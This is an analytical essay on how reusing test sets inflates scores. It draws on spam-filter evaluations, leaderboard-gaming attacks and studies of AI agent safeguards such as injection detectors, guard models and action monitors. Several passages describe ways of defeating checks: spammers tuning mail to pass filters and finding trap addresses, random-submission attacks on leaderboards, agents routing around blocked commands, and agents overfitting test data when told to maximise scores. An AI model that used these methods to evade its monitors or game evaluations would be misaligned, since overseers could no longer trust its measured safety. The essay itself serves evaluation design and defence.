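Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam set up a test to deal with these problems at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Their *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* describes how it worked. The test software gave a filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter labelled each message as spam or legitimate and scored how much it resembled spam. The software then gave the filter the correct label, as if the user had corrected every mistake immediately, and moved on to the next message. Filters had no network access, so they could not look up senders on blocklists.

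Twelve groups entered 44 filters in 2005, and the organisers added nine versions of popular open-source filters. Each group submitted its filters before receiving the public mail, then ran the same filters on it. The groups never received the private mail. The organisers ran the filters on Mr. X's messages, and two other volunteers, S. B. and T. M., ran them on their own mail without showing it to the organisers. Builders of safeguards for AI agents could have them tested in the same way.

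The public collection was partly artificial. Its legitimate mail came from the energy company Enron. A US regulator had released employees' messages during an investigation, and about 43,000 of them still had nearly complete headers, but only about 5 percent of those were spam. The organisers therefore added some 50,000 spam messages from 2005, changing the dates, names and addresses so that Enron's staff seemed to have received them in 2001 and 2002. A filter might have learned to recognise these changes instead of spam, so the organisers searched for signs of the editing and removed a handful, such as incorrect daylight saving time.

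The filter with the best overall result came from Andrej Bratko's group at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. It compared how well a message could be compressed alongside earlier spam and alongside earlier legitimate mail. Its results differed considerably between collections:

| Collection | Messages | Share that was spam | Spam missed | False alarms | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
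| Public (Enron) | 92,189 | 57% | 0.95% | 0.23% | 0.019% |
| Mr. X (private) | 49,086 | 82% | 0.34% | 1.52% | 0.069% |
| S. B. (private) | 7,006 | 11% | 11.74% | 0.16% | 0.285% |
| T. M. (private) | 170,201 | 11% | 3.43% | 0.36% | 0.135% |

The ranking error is the chance that the filter gives a random legitimate message a more spam-like score than a random spam message. It is useful for comparing filters because it does not depend on the score cutoff each filter uses to classify a message as spam.

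The filter caught 99 percent of the public spam and an even larger share of Mr. X's, although it also blocked more of his legitimate mail. Its catch rate fell to 88 percent on S. B.'s spam, which might look like a sign of tuning to public mail if Mr. X's results were left out. S. B.'s collection was difficult for nearly every filter. It had only 775 spam messages to learn from, and almost half of its legitimate mail came from four mailing lists. Meyer suggested in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* that a filter trained on thousands of messages from those lists would learn to treat anything that arrived through them as legitimate, including spam.

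### What the public and private results showed

Cormack and Lynam found in a preliminary analysis that the public and private collections differed no more than the private ones differed from one another. They had expected large anomalies in the public results. Lynam later concluded that the differences did not substantially confound the evaluation, and that researchers could therefore rely on public collections.

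The rankings support this conclusion. All four filters from Bratko's group finished in the top seven on every collection. Some filters' rankings varied more. An IBM filter, for example, came eighth on the public mail, 35th on Mr. X's and third on T. M.'s. A bug made it fail on every message larger than 100 kilobytes, which is a more likely explanation than tuning.

The public mail seems to have been somewhat easier. Of the 46 filters in Lynam's results that ran on all four collections, 27 had their lowest ranking error on the public one. If the collections had been equally difficult, about 12 would have. Cormack (2006) wrote in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* that the results indicated that no filter had detected the altered spam. Lynam's table leaves some room to doubt this, because the spam and the legitimate mail came from different places and years, and the organisers may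 not have removed every trace of these differences.

The 2006 track used new mail:

| Collection | Messages | Ranking error of the best filter overall |
|---|---|---|
| Public, English | 37,822 | 0.054% |
| Public, Chinese | 64,620 | 0.004% |
| Mr. X (private) | 49,174 | 0.036% |
| S. B. (private) | 11,969 | 0.130% |

The Chinese mail was very easy to filter, probably because all the legitimate messages came from a mailing list and all the spam from addresses set up to attract it. On the public English mail, the best filter's error was between its errors on the two private collections. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) lists a leading filter from each of the nine groups. Four showed the same pattern, and the other five did slightly better on the public English mail than on either private collection.

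The 2006 track also tested filters with delayed corrections, which typically arrived after 500 to 1,000 more messages. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* reports that with the delay, the best filter's error on the public English mail rose from 0.054 to 0.167 percent. That increase was larger than the difference between the filter's results on public and private mail when corrections were immediate, so a test's assumptions about the user can matter more than whether its mail is public.

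The public mail for 2007 was more realistic. Cormack and Lynam (2007) described it in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* as all 75,419 messages delivered to one server between 8 April and 6 July, so the spam and legitimate mail no longer came from different periods. According to Egressif's *Spam filtering*, the private collection was again Mr. X's mail, this time 161,975 messages.

### Why was the difference so small?

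TREC 2007 could not measure a score gap between fresh mail and mail that developers had already seen, mainly because nobody had trained a filter on the public mail. Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines*, set the deadline for filters at 12 July and released the public mail on 13 July, a week after the last message in it had arrived. Participants also had to run exactly the software they had submitted. Both the public and the private messages were therefore fresh, or close to it.

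This limits what we can infer about overfitting from Lynam's conclusion. A public test set can give much the same results as a private one if the safeguards are finished before its release. That condition isn't met when someone trains a filter on the Enron collection today and then reports its score on the same messages. Cormack and Lynam were aware of the problem and suggested using the public mail in another blind test before releasing it generally. Cormack also said that the private collections would remain in escrow for testing new filters.

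The organisers also replaced the test mail every year. Entrants in 2006 could train on the 2005 public collection, but the organisers scored them on four new collections. Each group could enter only four filters, so it had little chance to try many versions and keep the one that scored best by luck. Organisers of machine-learning contests with hidden test data have often found small gaps too.

The filters' ability to learn during the test may have reduced the difference further. Every filter received the correct label after each message, so it could adapt to a new mailbox within a few thousand messages. What its builders had learned from earlier mail would have mattered less as the test went on.

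There were two possible conflicts of interest. Tony Meyer, who entered four versions of the open-source filter SpamBayes in 2005, already had access to T. M.'s mail, so he left those results out of his analysis. His first filter ranked ninth on that mail and between 13th and 17th on the other three collections. This may reflect a small advantage, but other filters' ranks varied as much without such access. In 2007 Cormack entered filters while running the track, which he disclosed in the abstract of his entry in NIST's *Proceedings* (2007). Those scores warrant more caution than the others, though there is no sign that he tuned his filters to the test mail.

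### Virus Bulletin's tests on live mail

TREC's entrants were mostly universities and open-source developers with little to gain from a high score. Commercial vendors had a stronger motive to tune their products. Virus Bulletin's *Introducing VB anti-spam testing* (2009) announced a regular test of spam filters because buyers had few facts to guide them and vendors did not know how their products compared with others. iTnews' *Virus Bulletin names top spam blockers* reported that the second round used archived spam as well as live mail.

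The test, now called VBSpam, uses live mail. According to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam methodology*, the company receives spam from outside suppliers and its own traps and forwards it to all the products without undue delay. A vendor can't prepare for a particular message that hasn't been sent yet. It may receive the same campaign through its own customers or a commercial feed, but what it learns from that also helps its customers.

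*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2025) covers 16 days of testing in November 2025, with 100,878 spam messages, 1,061 legitimate ones and 31 newsletters. Nine of the ten commercial products caught more than 99 percent of the spam. The best, SEPPmail, missed one message, while the basic version of the open-source filter Rspamd caught 79 percent. The final score is the catch rate minus five times the false-alarm rate, so a few false alarms can decide an award. Coro caught 99.758 percent of the spam but blocked four legitimate messages, which lowered its score by 1.874 points to 97.884, just below the 98 needed for certification.

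There appears to be no public record of a vendor gaming VBSpam, but this is weak evidence of honesty, since the antivirus cases were also hard to detect. A spam filter could easily recognise VBSpam, because the mail arrives from Virus Bulletin's network address and the recipients' addresses all end in the same test domain. A vendor could use stricter settings for that domain. The tester could check for this by sending some of the same messages from an unfamiliar address to an unfamiliar domain and comparing the results.

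Virus Bulletin's rules make cheating harder. In the public test, vendors may only use enhancements that are available to the general public, although they don't have to publish their settings. Between official test periods, they receive weekly feedback, including copies of up to 400 misjudged messages per category. The feedback stops during official periods, and vendors can't withdraw from a public test once the official period has begun.

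Vendors can still choose whether to take part publicly. Half of the products in the November 2025 test were tested privately, and Virus Bulletin published nothing about their results. A vendor can test privately until its product does well and then enter the public test. Customers may benefit from the improvements, but the published scores probably make spam filters in general look better than they are.

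Scores have also fallen when spam changed, which suggests that vendors could not get good results simply by tuning their filters to the test. Virus Bulletin (2013) reported that nine of 19 products missed at least twice the share of spam they had missed in the previous test, and only three improved.

### Senders who tune their mail to filters

A spammer can treat a filter as a test to pass. Open-source filters are free, so a spammer can install one, run a draft through it, and change the wording, links or layout until the message gets through. For filters that aren't public, the spammer can open accounts with large mail providers, send drafts to them, and see which reach the inbox. Legitimate marketing companies check their newsletters the same way.

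Here the sender fits a message to a fixed filter, which reverses the usual roles. The easiest target is a filter that anyone can download and that rarely changes. A filter that learns from its user's corrections is harder to target, because the sender can't reproduce that user's mailbox.

Răileanu and Luca described a phishing campaign on 3 November 2025 that got past most of the products in the test. It posed as an Office 365 renewal notice, and Virus Bulletin observed it for only two hours and 21 minutes. In another case, the attacker wrote a false insurance refund into a support ticket so that Freshservice, a legitimate service, would email it to the victim. These cases show how senders can exploit services that filters treat as safe or campaigns that filters don't yet recognize, but they don't prove that the senders had tried their messages on filters first.

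### Why testers keep trap addresses secret

Much of the spam in these tests comes from trap addresses, which nobody uses for personal or business email. Operators hide them on web pages or reuse abandoned addresses, then wait for spammers to add them to their mailing lists. Almost all the mail they receive is unsolicited, so operators can collect spam without reading anyone's private mail. Blocklist operators also use traps to identify servers that send spam.

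Spammers therefore try to find the traps and remove them from their lists, a practice known as listwashing, while still mailing everyone else. If a sender can tell when a mailing has hit a trap, for instance because a blocklist adds the server soon afterwards, the search can be short. Suppose a list of 1,024 addresses contains one trap. The sender mails half the list, sees whether a block follows, and keeps halving the group that contains the trap. Ten rounds are enough to identify it, or the sender can stop after seven and delete the eight addresses that remain. Real lists may contain many traps, and servers get blocked for other reasons, so the search usually takes longer. Trap operators can slow it further by waiting until several traps have received a mailing before they report it.

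A sender can skip this effort if a trap address leaks. Virus Bulletin replaces every reference to the original trap in a message, including the domain, before passing the message to the products, partly to protect intellectual property. Otherwise, the copies it sends vendors as feedback would reveal its traps. This may not remove every clue, because a link can contain a code that only the sender can match to an address.

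Operators also have to keep adding new traps. Once senders know about a trap, it receives less spam even though ordinary users receive as much as before. An undiscovered trap can become unrepresentative too, since it may be on old lists that newer spammers don't use.

Listwashing can make a test score too high even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. Suppose spammers send users 1,000 messages, 900 from careless senders and 100 from careful ones who have removed the trap addresses from their lists. A filter catches 99.9 percent of the careless senders' mail and 80 percent of the careful senders' mail. The traps receive mail only from the careless senders, so the catch rate is 99.9 percent in the test but 97.9 percent for users. About 21 spam messages reach users, whereas the test result would predict one. The score would be too high even if every test message were new to the filter, so replacing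 old messages with fresh ones from the same traps would not correct it.

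## How much does reusing a test inflate the score?

Reusing a large test set usually inflates scores by about a point or less if builders see only their scores, not the test examples. On a test with a few hundred seeds, trying many versions of a safeguard can inflate the score by five points or more, and someone who deliberately exploits the scores can push it much higher. Researchers worked out the theory around 2015, and most measurements since have found less overfitting than it allows.

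Builders can overfit a test without seeing it because they can learn about its contents from each score. Suppose a monitor catches 160 of 200 secret seeds. Its builder adds a rule that blocks any command deleting a backup, and the new version catches 163. The builder now knows that three of the seeds the old version missed delete backups. After many rounds, the monitor may have rules for most of the seeds in the test but none for equally harmful commands that the tester left out.

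### Choosing the best of twenty versions

Luck can inflate a score even if the builder learns nothing about the seeds. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a safeguard, each with a true catch rate of 80 percent, and scores them all on the same 200 seeds. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. Most versions score between 77 and 83 percent. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 20 is on average almost 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, or about 85 percent. The company releases that version and advertises 85 percent, but the version's true catch rate is still 80 percent.

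Choosing the top version did no harm, since the others were no better. If the versions had differed a lot in quality, the one with the top score would probably have been better than most of the others. The company's mistake was to advertise the same score it had used to choose the version.

The table shows the average score of the best version when every version has a true catch rate of 80 percent and the scores are independent:

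| Seeds | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| 200 | 83% | 85% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 81% | 81% |

The inflation depends more on the number of seeds than on the number of versions. Using four times as many seeds halves it, while going from 20 versions to 100 increases it by only about a third.

Real versions of a safeguard usually share most of their design and miss many of the same seeds. If the seeds happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and no version gains an advantage. If the scores have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of the 20 versions would average about 82.6 percent instead of 85.

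Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, applied this reasoning to the 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on Chatbot Arena. They calculated how large a lead a company would need to rule out luck. The 27 variants raised the required lead by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent variants would have, depending on how similar the 27 were to each other. Outsiders can't calculate the required lead exactly, because only the company knows how many variants it tried and how similar they were.

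The correlation also depends on how the tester combines results. Yang and Chen compared five closely related models on two tests, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. The models' results had a correlation of about 0.9 when all the questions were pooled, but only 0.46 when the two test scores were averaged, which is how the leaderboard ranked models. The correlation was lower for the average because the smaller test produced 91 percent of its random variation. Similarly, if a tester averaged a catch rate on 180 deletion commands with one on 20 data thefts, the thefts would contribute about 90 percent of the random variation, and a version would be more likely to stand out by luck.

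In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants privately raised the best Chatbot Arena rating by about 100 points. They also submitted several variants to the real site and found that this could give a company an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

### Combining random submissions

A competitor can gain much more by combining submissions than by picking the best one. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* for machine-learning contests like those on the website Kaggle. Competitors receive the test items without the correct labels, submit predicted labels, and see a score on a public leaderboard.

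In this attack, a competitor submits *k* lists of random yes-or-no answers for a test with *n* items and keeps the lists that score above 50 percent, which about half do by luck. The competitor then makes a final list by taking the majority answer for each item among the kept lists. Their slight advantages add up, while their random errors tend to cancel out. The final list beats 50 percent by an amount on the order of √(*k*/*n*), although the competitor has learned nothing about the subject of the contest.

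With 200 items and 200 random lists, a rough calculation gives the majority list a score of about 71 percent and the best single list about 60 percent. With 4,000 items instead of 200, the majority list would score only about 55 percent. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final list scored well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

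Kaggle tried to prevent overfitting by limiting how often people could submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reported scores. Blum and Hardt proposed a rule called the Ladder, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score, so the competitor can't tell whether the new submission was slightly better or much worse.

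One version of the Ladder compares the two submissions item by item and accepts a gain only if it exceeds one standard error of the difference, calculated from those results. Suppose a monitor scores 80 percent on 200 seeds. A new version catches six seeds that the old one missed and misses two that the old one caught, a gain of 2 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so the tester reports 82 percent. If the new version had caught four of the missed seeds instead of six, the gain would have been 1 point and the standard error about 1.2, so the tester would have reported 80 percent again.

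Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable fixed margin, the Ladder's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of that number. They also used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions. The rankings barely changed, so the rule did little harm to those competitors. It would do more harm in a test with few seeds, where many real improvements are too small to pass.

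Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported that a competitor could still severely overfit the leaderboard when the test set was small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor controls. A vendor that sells one engine under several brands could get extra feedback in the same way.

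### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a test set that analysts can consult many times. The analyst can use a training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Applied to a safeguard, it would work like this:

1. The tester sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of times the algorithm may reveal a held-out score.
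2. The builder submits a version, and the algorithm scores it on both the open seeds and the held-out ones.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, after the algorithm adds some random noise to the comparison, it returns the score on the open seeds.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

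Suppose a version catches 85 percent of the open seeds and 83 percent of the held-out ones. The builder gets 85 percent, which they could have calculated themselves, and learns only that the held-out score is close to it. If the next version catches 95 percent of the open seeds and 81 percent of the held-out ones, the builder gets a figure near 81 percent and learns that the latest changes were probably too specific to the open seeds. The noise keeps the builder from working out how any single held-out seed affected the answer.

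Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on examples that each had a random label and 10,000 random attributes, so no program could predict the labels with a true accuracy above 50 percent. An analyst who used an ordinary held-out set of 10,000 examples both to choose 500 promising attributes and to score the finished program would have reported an accuracy of more than 63 percent. Thresholdout prevented this inflation. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did help predict the labels, an analyst using Thresholdout could still find a good program.

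The method's formal guarantee requires far more examples than a safeguard test normally has. Suppose a tester wants 20 answers, all within 10 points of the truth, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of one revealed score. The paper's formula then requires about 1.1 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues said they didn't intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with much less noise. But a tester with 200 seeds would be using the method without its guarantee.

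### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* rebuilt two of the best-known image-recognition tests, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, after researchers had tuned programs on the same test pictures for almost a decade. The study took new pictures from the original sources and repeated the original labelling process. For ImageNet, the new pictures also came from a similar period to the old ones.

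Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the order of the programs hardly changed. One of the best ImageNet programs fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. The later programs' gains were real, since each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

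The study attributed most of the drop to harder pictures, and ImageNet scores returned almost to their original level on the easiest new pictures. The comparison can't rule out that overfitting had raised every program's score by about the same amount, because that would not have changed the differences between the scores.

Kaggle's contests allowed a cleaner comparison. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which it uses for scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. If the division is random, the two parts are equally difficult and equally old. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no overfitting in most of them. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the difference was typically less than 1 point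 of accuracy.

Five of the 34 contests that scored accuracy had noticeably larger average differences. In some, the organisers had not divided the data randomly. Others had very small test sets, including one with 90 public examples. Another contest had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from recordings of only seven people, so they contained much less independent information than 4,000 unrelated examples would. Roelofs and colleagues recommended 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

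Kaggle's competitors also had a reason to avoid overfitting, because Kaggle picked the winners by their scores on the private part of the test set. A vendor whose customers see only the public score doesn't have that reason.

### Language-model benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing a model's settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. With 30 combinations of settings, using the test set raised the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. It raised the score by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a much smaller test, in which language models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The rankings stayed the same, except that two models on the language test swapped places, and their scores were too close to tell apart.

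The inflation was small partly because the same settings came first on both sets of data in 48 percent of the CIFAR-10 runs and 13 percent of the language runs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no harm from excessive tuning in about 60 percent of the runs it analysed. However, Fregonara and colleagues measured only one round of random search. A builder who studies each result before choosing the next version could overfit more, and so could an industry that uses the same test for years.

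AI agents now do some of this tuning, and they can try many more versions than a person can. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents improve models on eight datasets. The agents could submit models for scoring but not open the test data. The researchers then summarised each successful approach in a prompt of 32 tokens, about two dozen words, and gave it to a new agent that had no access to the scores. The new agents largely matched the original results. Such a short prompt can hold general choices, such as the model's design and training schedule, but not many details of particular test examples. Agents also did as well or better when they learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best.

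The results changed when the researchers gave the agents the test data and told them to maximise the score whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents scored more than 10 percent better on that data than on data they had never been given. The advantage disappeared when new agents worked from short summaries. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which BART, a small and fairly old language model, scored 92 percent on a general-knowledge test after training on public test items. The best model on the official leaderboard scored 80.9 percent.

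More detailed scores can also make a hidden test easier to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) adapted the random-submission attack to four language-model benchmarks, each covering five to ten tasks. The attack generated thousands of random rules for choosing which of two existing models answered each question, then combined the successful rules by majority vote. The paper compared two kinds of feedback. With the first, the leaderboard revealed a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. With the second, it revealed the submission's score on every task, provided that no earlier submission had beaten it on all of them.

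The combined system never came first on the held-out questions. It came first on the reused questions in 95 percent of trials with task scores and 49 percent with overall records alone, averaged over the four benchmarks. The difference was largest on the ten-task benchmark HELM Lite, at 99.2 percent with task scores and 0.8 percent without them. These trials were deliberate attacks with 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi left open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

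Their result complicates Blum and Hardt's explanation of why reuse inflates scores only mildly on ordinary leaderboards. Blum and Hardt suggested that developers who act only on clear improvements over the previous best in effect follow the Ladder's rule. But when a test has many scores, many more submissions can set a record on some combination of them. Safeguard tests usually have several scores, because buyers want to know the number of false alarms and the catch rate for each kind of harm.

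### Do the mild results carry over to safeguards?

They should carry over to ordinary development, because a company usually compares a handful of similar designs, not thousands of random ones. Many of the changes that improve a monitor, such as using a better language model or adding a second pass, are also easy to describe in a few words and should help with almost any seed. Anthropic compared several designs for its monitor on 52 real dangerous actions. If five designs were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.75, choosing the one with the highest score would inflate its catch rate by about 3 points. The standard error for a set that small is more than 5 points, so chance differences in which actions were included could easily matter more than the inflation from choosing between designs.

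The studies also suggest that a buyer who only wants the best safeguard can often trust a test's ranking, even after builders have reused the test. The ranking is less helpful to someone deciding whether a safeguard is good enough to let an AI agent work unsupervised. That person needs to know the actual catch rate, and the ImageNet scores fell by more than 10 points on new pictures that researchers had tried to match to the originals.

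Safeguard tests are also much smaller than the tests that showed mild inflation. The Kaggle researchers recommend at least 10,000 examples, which is 50 times the size of a 200-seed test. Seeds are often related, too. If a tester writes 200 seeds by varying ten incidents, a builder who works out how to catch one incident may pass 20 seeds at once. The test then behaves more like one with ten examples, much as the contest with recordings from seven people behaved like a smaller one.

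The bigger difference is probably how builders use test results. A Kaggle competitor sees a score, but someone improving a monitor normally reads the commands it missed and works out why. This can reveal a general weakness, but it also lets the builder write fixes that are too narrow. Suppose a monitor catches 160 of 200 seeds and its builder writes rules that match 20 of the missed commands but almost nothing else. The score rises from 80 to 90 percent, while the catch rate on fresh seeds stays at about 80 percent. This one round of narrow fixes inflates the score by twice as much as choosing the best of 20 independent versions.

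In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the agents with access to the test data are the closest comparison to such a builder. Their instructions pushed them to overfit, so the result doesn't show how much a careful engineer would overfit. An engineer can avoid most of the problem by studying failures on one set of seeds and measuring the catch rate on another.

Finally, attackers respond to the program, unlike the examples in image tests and Kaggle contests. Spammers, for instance, rewrite a message until it gets through. Suppose a monitor blocks 95 of 100 equally common methods of attack. A test that samples the methods at random gives it a catch rate of about 95 percent, even if every seed is fresh. But an attacker who can keep trying will eventually find one of the other five methods and use it every time. An AI agent could do something similar without meaning any harm, if it responds to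 a blocked command by looking for another way to finish its task. A larger test set would measure the catch rate more precisely, but it would not measure how quickly an attacker or an agent could find a method that works.

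## Do AI agent safeguards do worse on cases they were not built around?

AI agent safeguards usually do worse on cases they were not built around, and in some tests the catch rate falls by more than 50 percentage points. Overfitting explains only part of the drop. In many tests, the new cases were also harder than the old ones or involved a different kind of harm. In others, the testers designed their attacks to defeat the system under test.

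### The safeguards in use in 2026

Builders of AI agents rely on three main kinds of safeguard. One is the injection detector, which scans what an agent reads, such as web pages and emails, for hidden instructions, known as prompt injections. Some detectors block suspicious text, but according to Anthropic, the one in Claude Code adds a warning and lets the agent keep reading.

Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained to recognise harmful requests and replies. They judge text rather than actions, which limits their use with agents. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. Llama Guard's verdict depends on the text around the command, not on whether the deletion can be undone.

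Action monitors, like the one in Claude Code, allow or block what an agent is about to do. The one in *OSGuard* (2026) also receives the current state of the screen, and it can block actions unrelated to the task as well as unsafe ones. After a block, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action. Claude Code's monitor also lets the agent try again, but the user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

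A low score may therefore mean only that someone tested a safeguard on a job it was not made for. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85 percent of a curated set of violations but only 54 percent of the injections in AgentDojo, a public test for agents. Its false alarm rates were similar, at 9 and 10 percent. Llama Guard's builders trained it to recognise harmful content, and many injections contain none, so the 31-point difference is not evidence of overfitting.

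### Guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. Young suggested that the model had overfitted to public tests, or that its training data had included them.

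These figures are not catch rates, because they also count harmless prompts that a model correctly allowed. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A model that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the public set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's totals are detailed enough to estimate the catch rates on harmful prompts alone:

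| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Catch rate, public | Catch rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. Llama Guard's 26-point drop almost disappears, so the drop came mainly from the different mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard still lose roughly 40 points or more.

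Some of that loss is probably because the new prompts are harder. A typical public prompt is a request for a program that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's supplier database. Even a careful human reader might hesitate over that request. Young acknowledged that the new prompts might favour attack styles that were expected to work, and that the results could not prove contamination. A fairer test for overfitting would use new prompts as blunt as the public ones.

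Young suggested that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B might be a better choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But the small drop is no advantage, because the model did poorly on both sets. It caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

A tester can also look for overfitting without writing any new prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. In the usual kind of test, researchers train a detector on most of the prompts and score it on the rest. The detector has never processed the test prompts, but it has processed others from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that advantage:

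1. The tester sets one dataset aside.
2. The tester trains the detector on all the others.
3. The tester scores it on the dataset set aside.
4. The tester repeats this until every dataset has had a turn.

Fomin's detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processed a prompt. Their results can be expressed as the ranking error from the TREC spam tests, with malicious prompts in place of spam. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 0.4 percent in the usual test and 8.8 percent in the leave-one-dataset-out test. With three other language models, it rose from 0.1 or 0.2 percent to between 8 and 17 percent.

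The drop also varied a lot between datasets. Fomin compared the two methods on six datasets and found that accuracy fell by 1.2 points on one and 25.4 points on another.

One likely reason is that a detector can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. If all the Enron emails in the training data are harmless, a detector can do well by allowing anything that looks like an Enron email. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6 percent of the time, so the prompts did contain clues to their source. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the overall result barely changed, and he does not claim that these shortcuts caused the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

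Leaving out a dataset can remove most examples of one kind of attack from the training data, which may explain part of the drop. The method also doesn't measure what happens when attackers adapt.

The result matters for anyone who plants seeds, because a good score on secret seeds may not carry over to attacks that someone else writes. Suppose a tester writes 200 seeds, gives 100 to the builder and keeps the other 100 secret. The secret seeds are new to the safeguard, but they have the same author as the builder's seeds, and probably similar wording and formatting.

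Fomin also ran several existing safeguards on the collection:

| Safeguard | Harmful requests caught | Hidden injections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 8% | 4.2% |
| Fomin's detector, strict setting | 64.7% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard did well on the harm it was built for and poorly on injections. ProtectAI's low score is more worrying because its builders trained it specifically to detect injections. Deepset's injection detector caught 99.8 percent of attacks but flagged 82.4 percent of harmless prompts.

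Fomin also asked a general language model to detect injections, using four sets of instructions. Its catch rate on hidden injections ranged from 11 to 93 percent. A builder who chose the instructions by catch rate alone would have picked a set that led the model to flag 91 percent of the harmless emails in one dataset.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

Overfitting can cause false alarms as well as hide missed attacks. If the word "ignore" appears in many of the attacks a detector learns from, the detector may start flagging the word itself. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for this called NotInject. They looked for words that were much more common in injections than in ordinary text, and a language model and three human reviewers removed the irrelevant ones. The model then wrote 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers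 checked that the texts were safe.

The table compares false alarms on NotInject with false alarms on ordinary harmless text:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Deepset | 91.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
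| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

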